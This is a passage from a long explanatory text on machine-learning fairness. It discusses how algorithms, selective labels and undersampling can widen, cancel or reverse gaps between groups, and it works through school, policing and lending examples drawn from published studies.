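when d is at most n − 2. The table applies this to a school with 100 records per group and a noise variance of 1. To keep the comparison simple, it assumes that all features are independent and vary equally in both groups. The separate model in the last row has more features than records, so a different formula applies, n / (d − n − 1).

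| Features | Noise error, separate model (100 records) | Noise error, joint model (200 records) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| 190 | 1.12 | 21.1 |

When there are about as many features as records, essentially only one set of weights fits every record, including its noise, and those weights are often extreme. With many more features than records, many sets of weights fit perfectly and the method picks the smallest, so the error from noise falls again. The joint model has twice as many records as each separate model, so its error peaks at about 200 features, well past the separate models' peak at about 100. Near 200 features, any difference in how much wrong weights affect the two groups therefore has a large effect on ODD and a small one on EDD. This is why amplification peaks when the number of features is close to the number of the joint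 model's records. Near 100 features the opposite happens, and Subramonian and colleagues find that ADD can drop below 1.

Model size has a similar effect. When there are more features than records, amplification peaks when the model has about as many parameters as there are records, and it stays above 1 as the model grows further. When there are about as many features as records, the largest models amplify most. These results are for models with almost no regularization. With strong regularization, ADD returns to about 1, so the peak is partly a result of poor tuning.

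### Noise and the size of the ratio

For one special case, Subramonian and colleagues derive an approximate formula that depends only on noise. The groups are equal in size, and A's features vary mainly along a few dimensions while B's vary along more. If c is the noise variance in B divided by that in A, then

ADD ≈ c / |c − 1|

If we set the error of A's own model to 1, the error of B's own model is c. In the joint model, A's error falls to about zero and B's stays at about c.

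| Noise ratio c | EDD | ODD | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |

In this case, B loses nothing from joint training, even though the ADD is 11. The gap grows because A gains, and the ratio is so large because EDD was close to zero. In the CIFAR-100 results, by contrast, the hard group did worse. Reports of an amplification factor should therefore include each group's errors. The formula matched simulations fairly well, except that EDD grew less than predicted when B had very little noise.

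Joint training can also reduce a gap when labels are noisy. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour performed very differently. A network trained on both colours had only a small gap, because the same rule applied to both and it could learn that rule from the cleaner red digits. The earlier experiment with mislabelled patients gave a similar result when the groups were hard to tell apart.

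The theory and the first experiments disagree about training time. In a simple approximation, training for longer has the same effect as lowering λ. The theory therefore predicts that, in models with more parameters than records, amplification rises during training and then levels off. In Bell and Sagun's ResNet-18, amplification peaked at about 1.2 early in training and later fell to just above 1. A linear model can therefore reproduce amplification in balanced data and still be an unreliable guide to when a deep network should stop training.

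### Underestimation

An algorithm can also enlarge a gap by predicting a rare outcome less often than it occurs. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, call this *underestimation* and measure it for the disadvantaged group as

share predicted to get the good outcome / share that actually got it

A score below 1 means the model predicts too few good outcomes. They attribute this to *underfitting*, which happens when a model is too simple, or too strongly regularized, to capture the weaker patterns in its data.

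Suppose a college has complete and correct records of 100 applicants from each group. Each applicant's true chance of admission depends only on how strong the applicant is. Strong regularization pulls each estimated chance halfway towards the overall admission rate of 37.5%.

| Applicant | True chance | Number in A | Number in B | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90% | 40 | 10 | 64% |
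| Strong | 60% | 10 | 20 | 49% |
| Weak | 10% | 50 | 70 | 24% |

On average, the college admits 47 applicants from A and 28 from B. With a cutoff of 50%, a model that knew the true chances would predict 50 admissions in A and 30 in B. The regularized model predicts 40 and 10 because it rejects everyone in the middle row. B's score falls from 1.07 to 0.36, while A's falls only from 1.06 to 0.85. The selection-rate gap grows from 20 to 30 points and the accuracy gap from 3 to 5, even though the sample is balanced and faithful. Lost records also did harm by moving people near the cutoff to the wrong side of it.

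Blanzeisky and Cunningham tested the idea on 5,000 simulated college applicants, half from a favoured group and half from a disadvantaged one. Each applicant had an IQ score and an SAT score. The SAT score depended partly on group, and admission depended on the SAT score, so the favoured group got in more often. They trained seven kinds of model on 70% of the applicants, tested them on the rest and repeated each experiment 20 times. Underestimation grew as they added random noise to the scores and as they strengthened regularization in the four kinds of model that allow direct control of it. In a further test, underestimation was worst when admissions were rare and few applicants came from the disadvantaged group.

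Wang and colleagues give a compatible account of the English learners. In their analysis, a gap widens when the model scores more of the learners' top answers too low and wrongly gives more top scores to other students.

A low score doesn't prove underfitting, though. If everyone in B had a 40% chance of admission, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction would be to reject them all, and the score would be zero. Some underestimation comes from turning chances into yes-or-no answers, and a better algorithm can't remove it without making more mistakes. This may also explain part of the effect of noise, since noisy features leave fewer people in a small group with a chance above one half.

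The evidence on remedies is mixed. Blanzeisky and Cunningham gained only about 2% by taking underestimation into account when choosing a model's settings. They had more success adding invented records, made by relabelling some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as admitted or some admitted members of the favoured group as disadvantaged. Adding enough records to double the disadvantaged group's good outcomes gave erratic results, and with one method the score ranged from 0.21 to 3.3. When they tuned the number of additions, both methods brought the score close to 1. *Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy, 2021) reports a later test on simulated mortgage applications, in which searching for models that did well on both accuracy and underestimation worked better than adding records.

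### Gaps that change during training

A gap can change direction while a model trains. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, derive this for a simple linear model that learns from one record at a time. In the general case it passes through three phases. At first it does better on the group with more records, less varied features and one dominant outcome, because a crude guess is right for most of that group. Next it improves faster on the group whose features vary more, since larger values change the weights more at each step. In the end, if the steps are small, the advantage goes to the group with the larger value of

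share of the data × standard deviation of the features

When two groups have equal shares of the training data, the model favours the more varied group. A group with a fifth of the data would need four times the other group's standard deviation for the model to favour both equally. Small neural networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits also switched from favouring one group to favouring the other.

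In *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025), Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues found a gender gap that appeared late in the training of Pythia-6.9b, an open research language model that is weak by current standards. They gave the model sentences that mentioned two occupations and one pronoun, and asked for the gender of the person in one of the occupations. After about 80,000 training steps, the model kept improving when the right answer was "male", but its performance fell behind when the right answer was "female". Stopping at that point would have reduced their measure of unfairness by 92.5% and lowered accuracy on a standard language test by 1.7%. This result contrasts with Bell and Sagun's earlier warning that early stopping makes amplification worse.

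In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) recommend longer training for unbalanced data. When one group is small, the best model for everyone is very close to the best model for the majority alone. Training can reach the majority's model fairly soon and then move away from it very slowly, because the small group adds little to the total error. In one experiment, they cut one of ten image classes to 1% of its normal size. Depending on the network, reaching 90% training accuracy on that class took 145% to 450% more training than reaching 90% overall. At 80% of normal size, there was no delay. The delay is therefore a different effect from difficulty amplification, which also occurs in balanced data.

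Changing the algorithm can change how a gap between groups develops. *EQPO* (2025) compares a new method of training clinical reasoning models with the standard one, GRPO. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The performance gap between patient groups was consistently smaller with the new method, and the new method's advantage grew as training went on. This supports the view that the algorithm enlarges the gap, although the new method adjusts how much weight different groups receive, which is much like changing the sample.

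### Larger models

Bell and Sagun's wider networks amplified bias less, but results from 2026 don't show a general trend with model size. *Melange* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images and reports how much a fairness score changes when the test moves from text to images. In one family of models, the score dropped by 0.345 with 3 billion parameters and by 0.098 with 72 billion. But in a related family, two models of nearly the same size had drops of 0.121 and 0.287. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models had stronger biases about politicians, countries and companies.

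The broadest comparison covers 194 models that match images with text. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured accuracy on the group where each model was least accurate. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of men and women, and the other was to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object could mislead. The correlation between the number of parameters and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 for hair and only 0.05 for cars. Among models that differed only in size, the larger one was on average 4.2 points worse on cars, although it did better about as often as it did worse.

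The training data were a better predictor. The correlation with the amount of data was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages mix different architectures, but within the same architecture, models trained on larger and better-filtered collections also tended to do better.

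### Whether the data decide

Researchers who blame the sample can use these results to reply that, although an algorithm may widen a gap, the data determine which group is harder to learn. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) use an exactly solvable model to trace unfair predictions to the shape of the data. Jain and colleagues' three phases also depend on properties of the data, such as the variation within each group. Two groups with equal numbers of examples may not be equally informative. FairFace takes its photographs from Flickr, and Bell and Sagun's balancing doesn't ensure that every group's pictures are equally sharp or well lit, or that annotators judged age equally well for every group.

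Historical bias can also make one group harder to predict. Suppose a school has neglected group B's classes, and their teachers mark carelessly as a result. Earlier marks then predict less accurately which of B's students will pass, even if B's pass rate equals A's. A perfectly representative sample would contain this difference in predictability, and an algorithm could enlarge it.

Bias in models is also strongly linked to their training data at very large scale. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a web collection of about 400 million images. How often each gender appeared with particular content predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in the models CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This doesn't rule out amplification, because a model that exactly doubled every association in its data would still be perfectly predictable from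 the data. More data of the same kind doesn't always help either. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that going from 10 to 100 billion examples narrowed differences in performance between groups but left associations between gender and occupation as strong as before.

Bell and Sagun's own remedy supports the reply. They added more faces labelled black, the harder group, to the FairFace training set until that group had about 1.6 times as many images as each of the others, and the gaps shrank substantially. Showing the network that group's existing images twice as often helped less than adding new ones.

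The reply can't explain everything, because the data that are hard for one algorithm aren't always hard for another. Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of image categories by difficulty for each of their models. The rankings were always at least somewhat similar, so difficulty depends partly on the data, but for some pairs of models the similarity was weak. A simple measure of how far apart the categories lay in the data explained only 6% of the variation in difficulty, though a better measure might explain more. ResNet-18 also widened gaps that LeNet narrowed on the same kinds of tasks from the same image collection, and this difference must come from the networks.

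## The view that selection can cancel or reverse historical bias

The sampling view and the algorithm view both explain how an initial gap that disadvantages group B can widen, but selection can also narrow or reverse the gap. When a prejudiced official decides who enters the data, the members of the disfavoured group who get in may be unusually good, and a model trained on them may rate the whole group too highly. Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that under certain conditions a model's predictions become more favourable to a group as the official becomes more prejudiced against it. They call this *bias reversal*. It arises with selective labels, such as loan repayments, which a bank sees only for the loans it granted.

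### Police searches and a lower bar

Rambachan and Roth's main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search. The record includes some of what the officer notices, such as the person's age and the time and place, but leaves out other things, such as the person's behavior. The officer uses both the recorded and unrecorded information to estimate the chance of finding contraband. Let c be the burden of a search, on a scale where a find is worth 1. The officer searches a white pedestrian if the chance is at least c, and an African American pedestrian if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officer's prejudice.

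A data scientist then trains a model on the completed searches to predict from the recorded details whether a search will find contraband. Take all African American pedestrians with the same recorded details, and let μ be the share of them who carry contraband. For each person, the officer's estimate differs from μ by some amount u, because of behaviour that nobody writes down. The model's prediction for these pedestrians is

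prediction = μ + average of u among people whose u is at least c − τ − μ

Officers skip the people who seem harmless, so the second term is never negative and the model tends to overestimate the risk. As τ rises, officers search more people with a low u, and the average falls. Once τ reaches c, they search everybody, the second term is zero, and the prediction is correct. The predictions for white pedestrians don't depend on τ. So if the police used the model with a fixed cutoff, they would search the fewest African Americans when the training data came from the most prejudiced officers.

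Rambachan and Roth compare a model built on prejudiced searches with one built on less prejudiced searches, and take no position on whether either is fair. Their result therefore doesn't mean that the model treats African Americans well, or better than it treats whites.

### One entrance score, two pass rates

In admissions, hiring and lending, prejudice sets a higher standard for the disfavoured group, so fewer of its members enter the data. The direction of the effect is the same. Suppose 300 applicants from group A and 300 from group B all have the same score on a school's entrance test. An interviewer rates 100 in each group as strong, 100 as fair and 100 as weak, but doesn't record the ratings. In group A, strong applicants have an 80% chance of passing the course, fair applicants 60% and weak applicants 40%. In group B, which had worse teaching, the chances are 75%, 55% and 35%. If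 everyone were admitted, 60% of group A would be expected to pass and 55% of group B.

The interviewer admits A's strong and fair applicants, of whom 70% pass. The table shows three ways of treating B.

| Applicants admitted from B | Number admitted | Number who pass | B's pass rate in the data | A's pass rate in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and fair, as in A | 200 | 130 | 65% | 70% |
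| Strong and a third of the fair | 133 | 93 | 70% | 70% |
| Strong only | 100 | 75 | 75% | 70% |

With equal treatment, the historical gap of 5 points remains in the data. An interviewer who is somewhat harsher on B removes the gap, and a very harsh one reverses it. In the reversed case, a model given only the score and the group predicts a 75% chance of passing for everyone in B and 70% for everyone in A. If the school used these predictions to fill 300 places from these 600 applicants, it would give every place to B, and 165 of those admitted would pass. If it had given the places to A, 180 would have passed.

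B's selection ratio was 0.75 in the earlier example, where the school lost a quarter of B's passes. An interviewer who looks for likely passes raises the ratio above 1, to about 1.6 in A and, under the harshest policy, 2.5 in B. This is the main difference from the sampling view, in which good outcomes go missing. A gatekeeper who screens for good outcomes keeps them, and a stricter one keeps proportionally more of them.

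Whether a model favours a group is separate from how accurate it is about that group. Under the harshest policy, the model overestimates the pass rate by 10 points in A and by 20 in B, and this larger error is why B gains places. In the police case, prejudice makes the predictions for African Americans more accurate, because the officers search a more typical set of people. A school that predicted a pass for anyone with a chance above 50% wouldn't see any difference, since all the predictions in the table are above that cutoff.

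### Predicting the decision instead of the outcome

The reversal depends on what the model is trained to predict. A school could train it to predict admission, using all 600 applicants, or it could count every rejected applicant as a fail and train the model to predict who was both admitted and successful. Rambachan and Roth note that employers often use the hiring decision as the label, and that some medical applications fill in missing outcomes with zeros.

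| Label | Records used | A | B, same bar as A | B, strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the course | admitted applicants | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Admitted | all applicants | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Admitted and passed | all applicants | 47% | 43% | 25% |

With either of the last two labels, more prejudice against B lowers B's predictions, the familiar "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth prove this in general. The interviewer's prejudice affects these labels directly, whereas with the first label it affects only who is in the sample. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) had argued less formally that bias enters an algorithm through human choices about the outcome, the inputs and the training sample.

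A model that predicts the real outcome can be less profitable than one that predicts past biased decisions. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, considers a firm that inherits hiring records from a prejudiced manager and has to choose between a model of who turned out to be qualified and a model of whom the manager hired. The two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The firm earns more by predicting qualification below that level, and by predicting the manager's decisions above it.

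As prejudice approaches its maximum, the manager hires only the very best applicants from the disfavoured group, and nearly all of those hired are qualified. The qualification model then gives every applicant from that group a score close to 1, so the firm hires them all, while the copying model gives them scores close to 0, so the firm hires none. In Jin's simulations, half of the applicants are qualified, a qualified hire earns the firm 5 and an unqualified one costs it 6. Hiring everyone loses an average of 0.5 per applicant, so the copying model does better at this extreme.

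Jin's theorem applies when hiring everyone would lose money. It also assumes that, at high levels of prejudice, the applicants whom only the qualification model would hire are not too likely to be qualified. Jin proves this at the ends of the relevant range of prejudice, and it held between them in simulations with several common distributions. A firm that knew about the prejudice could presumably do better than either model by correcting for it.

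### Conditions for bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth's result requires all of the following:

- The outcome exists only for people the decision-maker selected, and the model trains on those people to predict that outcome.
- The decision-maker uses informative details that the data leave out.
- Prejudice only moves the bar. Within a group, the decision-maker ranks people by their real chance of the outcome, apart from random errors that are unrelated to the outcome and to the unrecorded details. The errors must also follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve.
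- The recorded outcome is correct.
- The model knows each person's group, or can work it out from other details.
- There is enough data, and nobody adjusts the model for selection or fairness.

Several of these could easily fail. An interviewer who relies on stereotypes, or who finds members of B harder to judge, may rank them badly, and Rambachan and Roth say that such cases could turn out differently. The labels can also be wrong. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes a university where students of different genders have equal potential but discrimination gives them different grades, and where grades exist only for those admitted, so discrimination and selection distort the same records. In the school example, if teachers recorded just one in ten of B's passes as fails, B's recorded pass rate in the harshest case would drop from 75% to 67.5%, below A's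 70%, and the reversal would disappear.

Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs can also remove the effect. In the harshest case, a model without that input predicts about 72% for everyone in A and B with this entrance score. Rambachan and Roth show that in other cases, a change in prejudice can move such a model's average predictions in the opposite direction from those of a model that uses group membership. This depends on whether the people at the edge of being searched or admitted resemble their own group or the other one.

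Kleinberg and colleagues defend giving a model data on race because the model can then correct for prejudice in its other inputs, as it could with household income in the earlier example of the alumni interviewer.

### Grades that exist only for admitted students

Testing researchers met the same problem before machine learning. To check whether an admissions test predicts college grades, they need grades, and only admitted students have them. The scores of admitted students usually vary less than those of all applicants, which is called *restriction of range*. In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) simulated 5,000 people whose test scores had a correlation of 0.60 with their later performance. Among the half with the highest scores, the correlation was 0.40.

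The test itself is no worse in this case, because selection on the score alone doesn't change the line that best predicts performance from the score. The correlation falls because the scores now vary less while other influences on performance vary as much as ever. In 1903 the statistician Karl Pearson published a correction:

R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, R is the estimate for all applicants, and k is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of admitted students' scores. For example, if r is 0.277 and k is 2, R is 0.50. In the simulation the formula gave 0.58, close to the true 0.60. But the correction reduces precision somewhat. Dunbar and Linn calculate that when k is 2, a sample of 100 needs about 117 more people to make the corrected figure as precise as the uncorrected one.

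Selection rarely depends on test scores alone, because admissions officers also weigh interviews, references and impressions. Dunbar and Linn repeated the exercise with selection on another variable that had a correlation of 0.90 with the test. The prediction line became flatter, because people with low scores now got in only if they had other strengths. When applied as if the test alone had determined selection, Pearson's formula gave a correlation of only 0.54. A longer version of the formula gave 0.59, but using it requires knowing the variable that determined selection.

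In the 1980s Robert Linn, an American researcher on educational testing, studied how this affects comparisons between groups. In one of Dunbar and Linn's examples, a college's overall rating of applicants correlates 0.50 with grades among all applicants, a test correlates 0.45 with grades, and the rating and the test correlate 0.50 with each other. Suppose this is true of both A and B and all three measures follow normal distributions, but the college admits the top half of A and only the top fifth of B, going by the rating. Although the two groups were identical before selection, the correlation between rating and grades among admitted students is then 0.33 in A and 0.26 in B, so the rating seems to work less well for B. Among admitted students with an average test score, B's grades are also 0.22 standard deviations higher than A's.

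In this case, an equation fitted to A to predict grades from test scores would predict grades that are too low for B. If the college had been more lenient with B, the predictions would be too high. Studies of American students have often found that an equation fitted to majority students tends to predict higher grades for minority students than they go on to get.

*Group differentiated prediction* (Linn and Hastings, 1984) examined this overprediction for Black students at 30 law schools. Linn and Hastings showed that selection on variables missing from the prediction equation can cause it. They then applied economist James Heckman's 1979 method, which estimates each applicant's chance of selection, then adds a term to the equation to account for the unrecorded qualities that selected people tend to have. This essentially eliminated the overprediction.

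This result doesn't prove that selection was the whole cause. Heckman's method relies on assumptions about how the unrecorded qualities are distributed, and nobody can check those assumptions directly. Linn and Hastings also found less overprediction where the equation was more accurate for white students, so weak predictors may explain part of the overprediction. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, suggest another possible cause. Black and Hispanic students may more often come from high schools whose graduates of every race do worse in college than their scores predict.

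If leniency did contribute to the overprediction, the law schools are a case of bias reversal that starts with favouritism instead of discrimination. Rambachan and Roth point out that a decision-maker who openly favours a group could produce data that lead a model to disfavour it.

### A fairness check on the wrong people

Kallus and Zhou also study selective labels, but the disadvantaged group in their loan simulation, described earlier, stayed behind even after a fairness adjustment. They attribute this to *disparate benefit of the doubt*, meaning that the bank had approved good borrowers with weak-looking applications more readily in one group than in the other.

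The school example can show how this happens if the files now include the interviewer's ratings. The model can use them, so its predictions are correct for every rating that the data cover, and bias reversal disappears. Suppose the school also wants equal opportunity, meaning that applicants who would pass have the same chance of admission in either group. Its old policy admitted A's strong and fair applicants but only B's strong ones. This policy meets the standard on the school's own data, because every student with a recorded pass had been admitted, which makes the rate 100% in both groups. Among all applicants, however, the policy admits 140 of the 180 in A who would pass (78%) and 75 of the 165 in B (45%).

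Admitting only strong applicants from both groups would be more even-handed, letting in 44% of those who would pass in A and 45% in B. But this policy looks worse on the school's data, where it seems to favour B because it admits all 75 of B's recorded passes and only 80 of A's 140. A school that tried to correct this apparent bias would start turning away strong applicants from B.

Kallus and Zhou's general formula compares how much each group's rate changes between the training data and the full population. For the old policy, the rate falls by 22 points in group A and 55 in group B, a difference of about 32 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. In their loan simulation, every rule that found the same share of good borrowers in each group of the training data, for shares from 58% to 95%, found a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers in the full population.

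They can correct the check if the school keeps the files of rejected applicants, even without outcomes. They give an admitted student more weight if that kind of applicant was less likely to get in. Weighting can't help with B's fair applicants under the old policy, because none of them got in. Rateike and colleagues work with policies that give every applicant some chance of admission, so every kind of applicant is eventually observed.

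### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is what the decision-maker knows. Rambachan and Roth's argument depends on the officer using information that the model never gets. If everything the officer used were in the data, u would be zero for everyone, and prejudice would have no effect on the predictions. Kallus and Zhou mostly assume that the data do include everything the decision-maker used, so a person with given features has the same chance of a good outcome in the training data as in the full population. They admit this assumption can fail, for example if applicants with better offers elsewhere withdraw.

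The two papers also measure different things. Rambachan and Roth follow one group's predictions as prejudice increases, without any fairness adjustment, while Kallus and Zhou compare two groups after an adjustment. Both effects could occur in the same bank, with unrecorded information inflating the disfavoured group's scores and a fairness check on past borrowers setting that group's threshold too high. Neither proof shows which effect would be larger.

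Both papers use records from Stop, Question and Frisk, the New York police programme. Rambachan and Roth took more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013 and simulated prejudice by discarding searches whose predicted risk fell below a cutoff that differed by race. They kept half of the searches each time and varied the African American share of that half from 80% to 95%. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model that predicted contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models that predicted the search itself, or a search that found contraband, put more of them there.

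Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimate that across the whole city it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

Neither analysis directly shows what such a model would do if police used it. Rambachan and Roth study only people the police had already searched, so their analysis leaves out any prejudice in the choice of whom to stop and search. Kallus and Zhou have to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped gave no more grounds for suspicion than the people they didn't stop. In Rambachan and Roth's simulation, the officers' reasons for suspicion help determine who enters the data but are not inputs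 to the model.

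## Does changing a group's share of the training data enlarge the gap?

A prejudiced interviewer or police officer changes which members of a group enter the data, but many warnings about biased data concern how many members enter it. The flood in the first section, for example, cut group B's share of the training data but left its pass rate about the same. In several experiments, the gap in predictions shrank when one group became rare and grew when researchers added more of that group's records. These results conflict with the common claim that reducing a group's share worsens an existing gap, though there are good reasons to expect that it would.

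### Why a small share might do harm

Estimates from a small group are noisier. For example, the crude model from the four-case school predicts whichever outcome is more common in the records of a student's group. Group A has thousands of records and a 60% pass rate. Group B's true pass rate is 55%, and its surviving records are a random sample.

| B's surviving records | Chance that fails outnumber passes | Average accuracy in B | Average accuracy gap |
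|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 51.9% | 8.1 points |
| 101 | 16% | 53.4% | 6.6 points |
| 401 | 2% | 54.8% | 5.2 points |

The historical gap alone produces an accuracy gap of 5 points, so the flood adds about 3 points if 25 files survive and almost nothing if 401 do. In this model, noise can only lower B's average accuracy, but it can widen or narrow the selection-rate gap. If B's true pass rate were 45%, a model trained on complete records would predict a fail for everyone in B. A model trained on a small sample would sometimes predict a pass for everyone in B instead, which would close the selection-rate gap.

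A small share can also harm a group because the larger group dominates the average error that training minimises. This does no harm if the same rule suits both groups. But suppose 60% of A and 40% of B pass, and the school has no other information about its students.

| Model | Training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Selection-rate gap | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
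| Uses the student's group | plenty of both groups | pass | fail | 100 points | 60% | 60% |
| Ignores the group | mostly A | pass | pass | 0 points | 60% | 40% |
| Ignores the group | mostly B | fail | fail | 0 points | 40% | 60% |

If a model can use group membership but has too few records of B to learn that B is different, it may behave like the model in the middle row. Losing B's records then removes the selection-rate gap and raises the accuracy gap from zero to 20 points. Whether a small share "worsens the disparity" therefore depends on which gap someone means.

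### Twenty-five synthetic datasets

In *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) compared random undersampling with other faults in the data. Each of their simulated people has a group, a resource such as skill or income, a second feature such as neighbourhood, and a yes-or-no outcome such as repaying a debt. They set up five scenarios, one of them without historical bias, and made five versions of each: an undistorted control, one with random undersampling of the disadvantaged group, one without the resource, one with a biased stand-in for the resource, and one with a biased stand-in for the outcome. They trained a random forest on each of the 25 datasets, with the person's group available as an input.

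The table compares the control with random undersampling. All figures are percentage points.

| Historical bias | Selection-rate gap, control | Selection-rate gap, undersampled | Accuracy gap, control | Accuracy gap, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| On two features, cancelling out | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| On one feature | 12.6 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| On the outcome | 11.2 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
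| On one feature and the outcome | 25.1 | 19.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In Castelnovo and colleagues' results, random undersampling reduced the selection-rate gap in all three cases where historical bias had left a sizeable one. The accuracy gap fell in two of those cases and rose by 0.2 points in the third. The clearest increases in the accuracy gap came where there was no existing disparity. These results hardly support their statement, which Baumann and colleagues later made too, that random undersampling may exacerbate existing disparities.

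These numbers are weak evidence because each comes from a single simulated dataset. Castelnovo and colleagues leave averaging over repeated simulations to future work. The disadvantaged group also seems to have been rare in the test data, which would make its measured accuracy noisy. With 300 test records and a true accuracy of 86%, chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by about 2 points, as much as the largest increase in the table.

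The results for a second version of the forest, which couldn't use group membership, are another reason for caution. With historical bias on one feature, the same rule is right for everybody, so the group's share should make little difference to this version. Its selection-rate gap still fell from 12.9 to 10.3 points, probably because the undersampling happened to leave a slightly better-off set of people. With bias on both the feature and the outcome, the gap for the forest that could use group membership fell from 25.1 to 19.1 points. This may be partly a real effect of the group's smaller share, since a forest with few examples of a group is less likely to learn that membership lowers the outcome. But the gap also fell for the version that couldn't use membership, from 13.1 to 10.3 points.

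The biased stand-in for the outcome had a much larger and steadier effect, raising the forest's selection-rate gap by 11 to 13 points under all five histories. On this evidence, someone with a limited budget for checking data would do better to check the labels than to count the members of each group.

Undersampling also made a fairness repair seem less harmful to accuracy than it was. When Castelnovo and colleagues forced equal selection rates in the last case in the table, overall accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.1% in the control, but only from 86.5% to 85.6% in the undersampled data. They explain that the drop was smaller in the undersampled data because the group was small, so the repair affected fewer people. But the accuracy gap after the repair was larger in the undersampled data, at 6.5 points compared with 3.7 in the control.

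### Random losses and filtered ones

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reprints simulations that Baumann published in 2023 with several of the same researchers. These simulations go much further in removing records. The researchers started with 100,000 people, split about equally between two groups. They randomly cut one group to 1% of the size of the other (about 500 people) and then, in steps, to less than 0.01% (about 5 people). Accuracy and all the fairness measures did not change until the group had almost disappeared.

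This is good evidence that a small share doesn't create a gap when both groups follow the same rule. In that simulation, a model trained only on the larger group would have been just as accurate for the smaller one. But the data contained no historical bias, so the result can't show what happens to an existing gap. The researchers suggest that heavy undersampling could make biases within the affected group less prevalent in the data, which would fit the smaller selection-rate gaps in the earlier experiment.

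Large gaps appeared when the researchers kept only people with low values of an important feature, as mentioned in the section on selective sampling, but it is less clear that the model caused them. If a school keeps only the files of the group B students with poor attendance, the pass rate at each level of attendance is still correct, and a good model will predict few passes for those students because few of them pass. The researchers attribute the lower acceptance rate to the kind of people who remained. If they filtered their test records the same way, as their description suggests, much of the gap reflects which people were left to test, and the full group might have done far better under the same model.

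### Small samples and lopsided samples

A group can have few records because the whole dataset is small or because the group's share of it is. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, separate the two cases:

- *Sample-size bias* is the gap between groups when a model trains on a given number of records, minus the gap when it trains on an unlimited number.
- *Underrepresentation bias* is the gap when the groups have given shares of the training data, minus the gap when their shares match the population.

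Either quantity can be negative. If the gap is 20 points with 100 records and would be 30 points with unlimited records, sample-size bias is −10 points. Zhioua and colleagues use the largest available training set in place of an unlimited one.

They tested five kinds of model on three standard datasets: Adult (American census records), a Dutch census, and COMPAS. For each training size, they drew 30 samples and trained a model on each. They also altered the data to make the historical gap larger or smaller. In the most extreme version of Adult, 90% of men and 10% of women had the good outcome.

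With that much inequality in the data, small samples generally produced smaller gaps. The difference reached 0.38, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, and was close to zero when both groups had the same rate of good outcomes. Zhioua and colleagues looked for the reason with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Sex contributed little when the sample was small and more as the sample grew. A model needs a fair number of records to learn that men in this dataset nearly always do well and women nearly always do badly.

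Changing the shares had a similar effect. Zhioua and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 records and varied the proportion of each sex, concentrating on splits where one sex made up less than 2%. In the very unequal data, most gaps were smaller at these extremes than with balanced shares. The extremes made the gaps larger in data with little or no initial inequality, but by less than they shrank them in the unequal data. Castelnovo and colleagues' selection-rate gaps followed the same pattern, rising slightly where there was no initial gap and falling where there was one.

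Zhioua and colleagues describe the smaller gaps as an underestimate of discrimination. That wording is a little misleading, because they tested the models on population-sized test sets, so a model trained on a small or lopsided sample really would treat the groups more alike in use. It would do so because it had learned too little from its data, and a school that later collected more data and retrained the model could be surprised when the gap grew.

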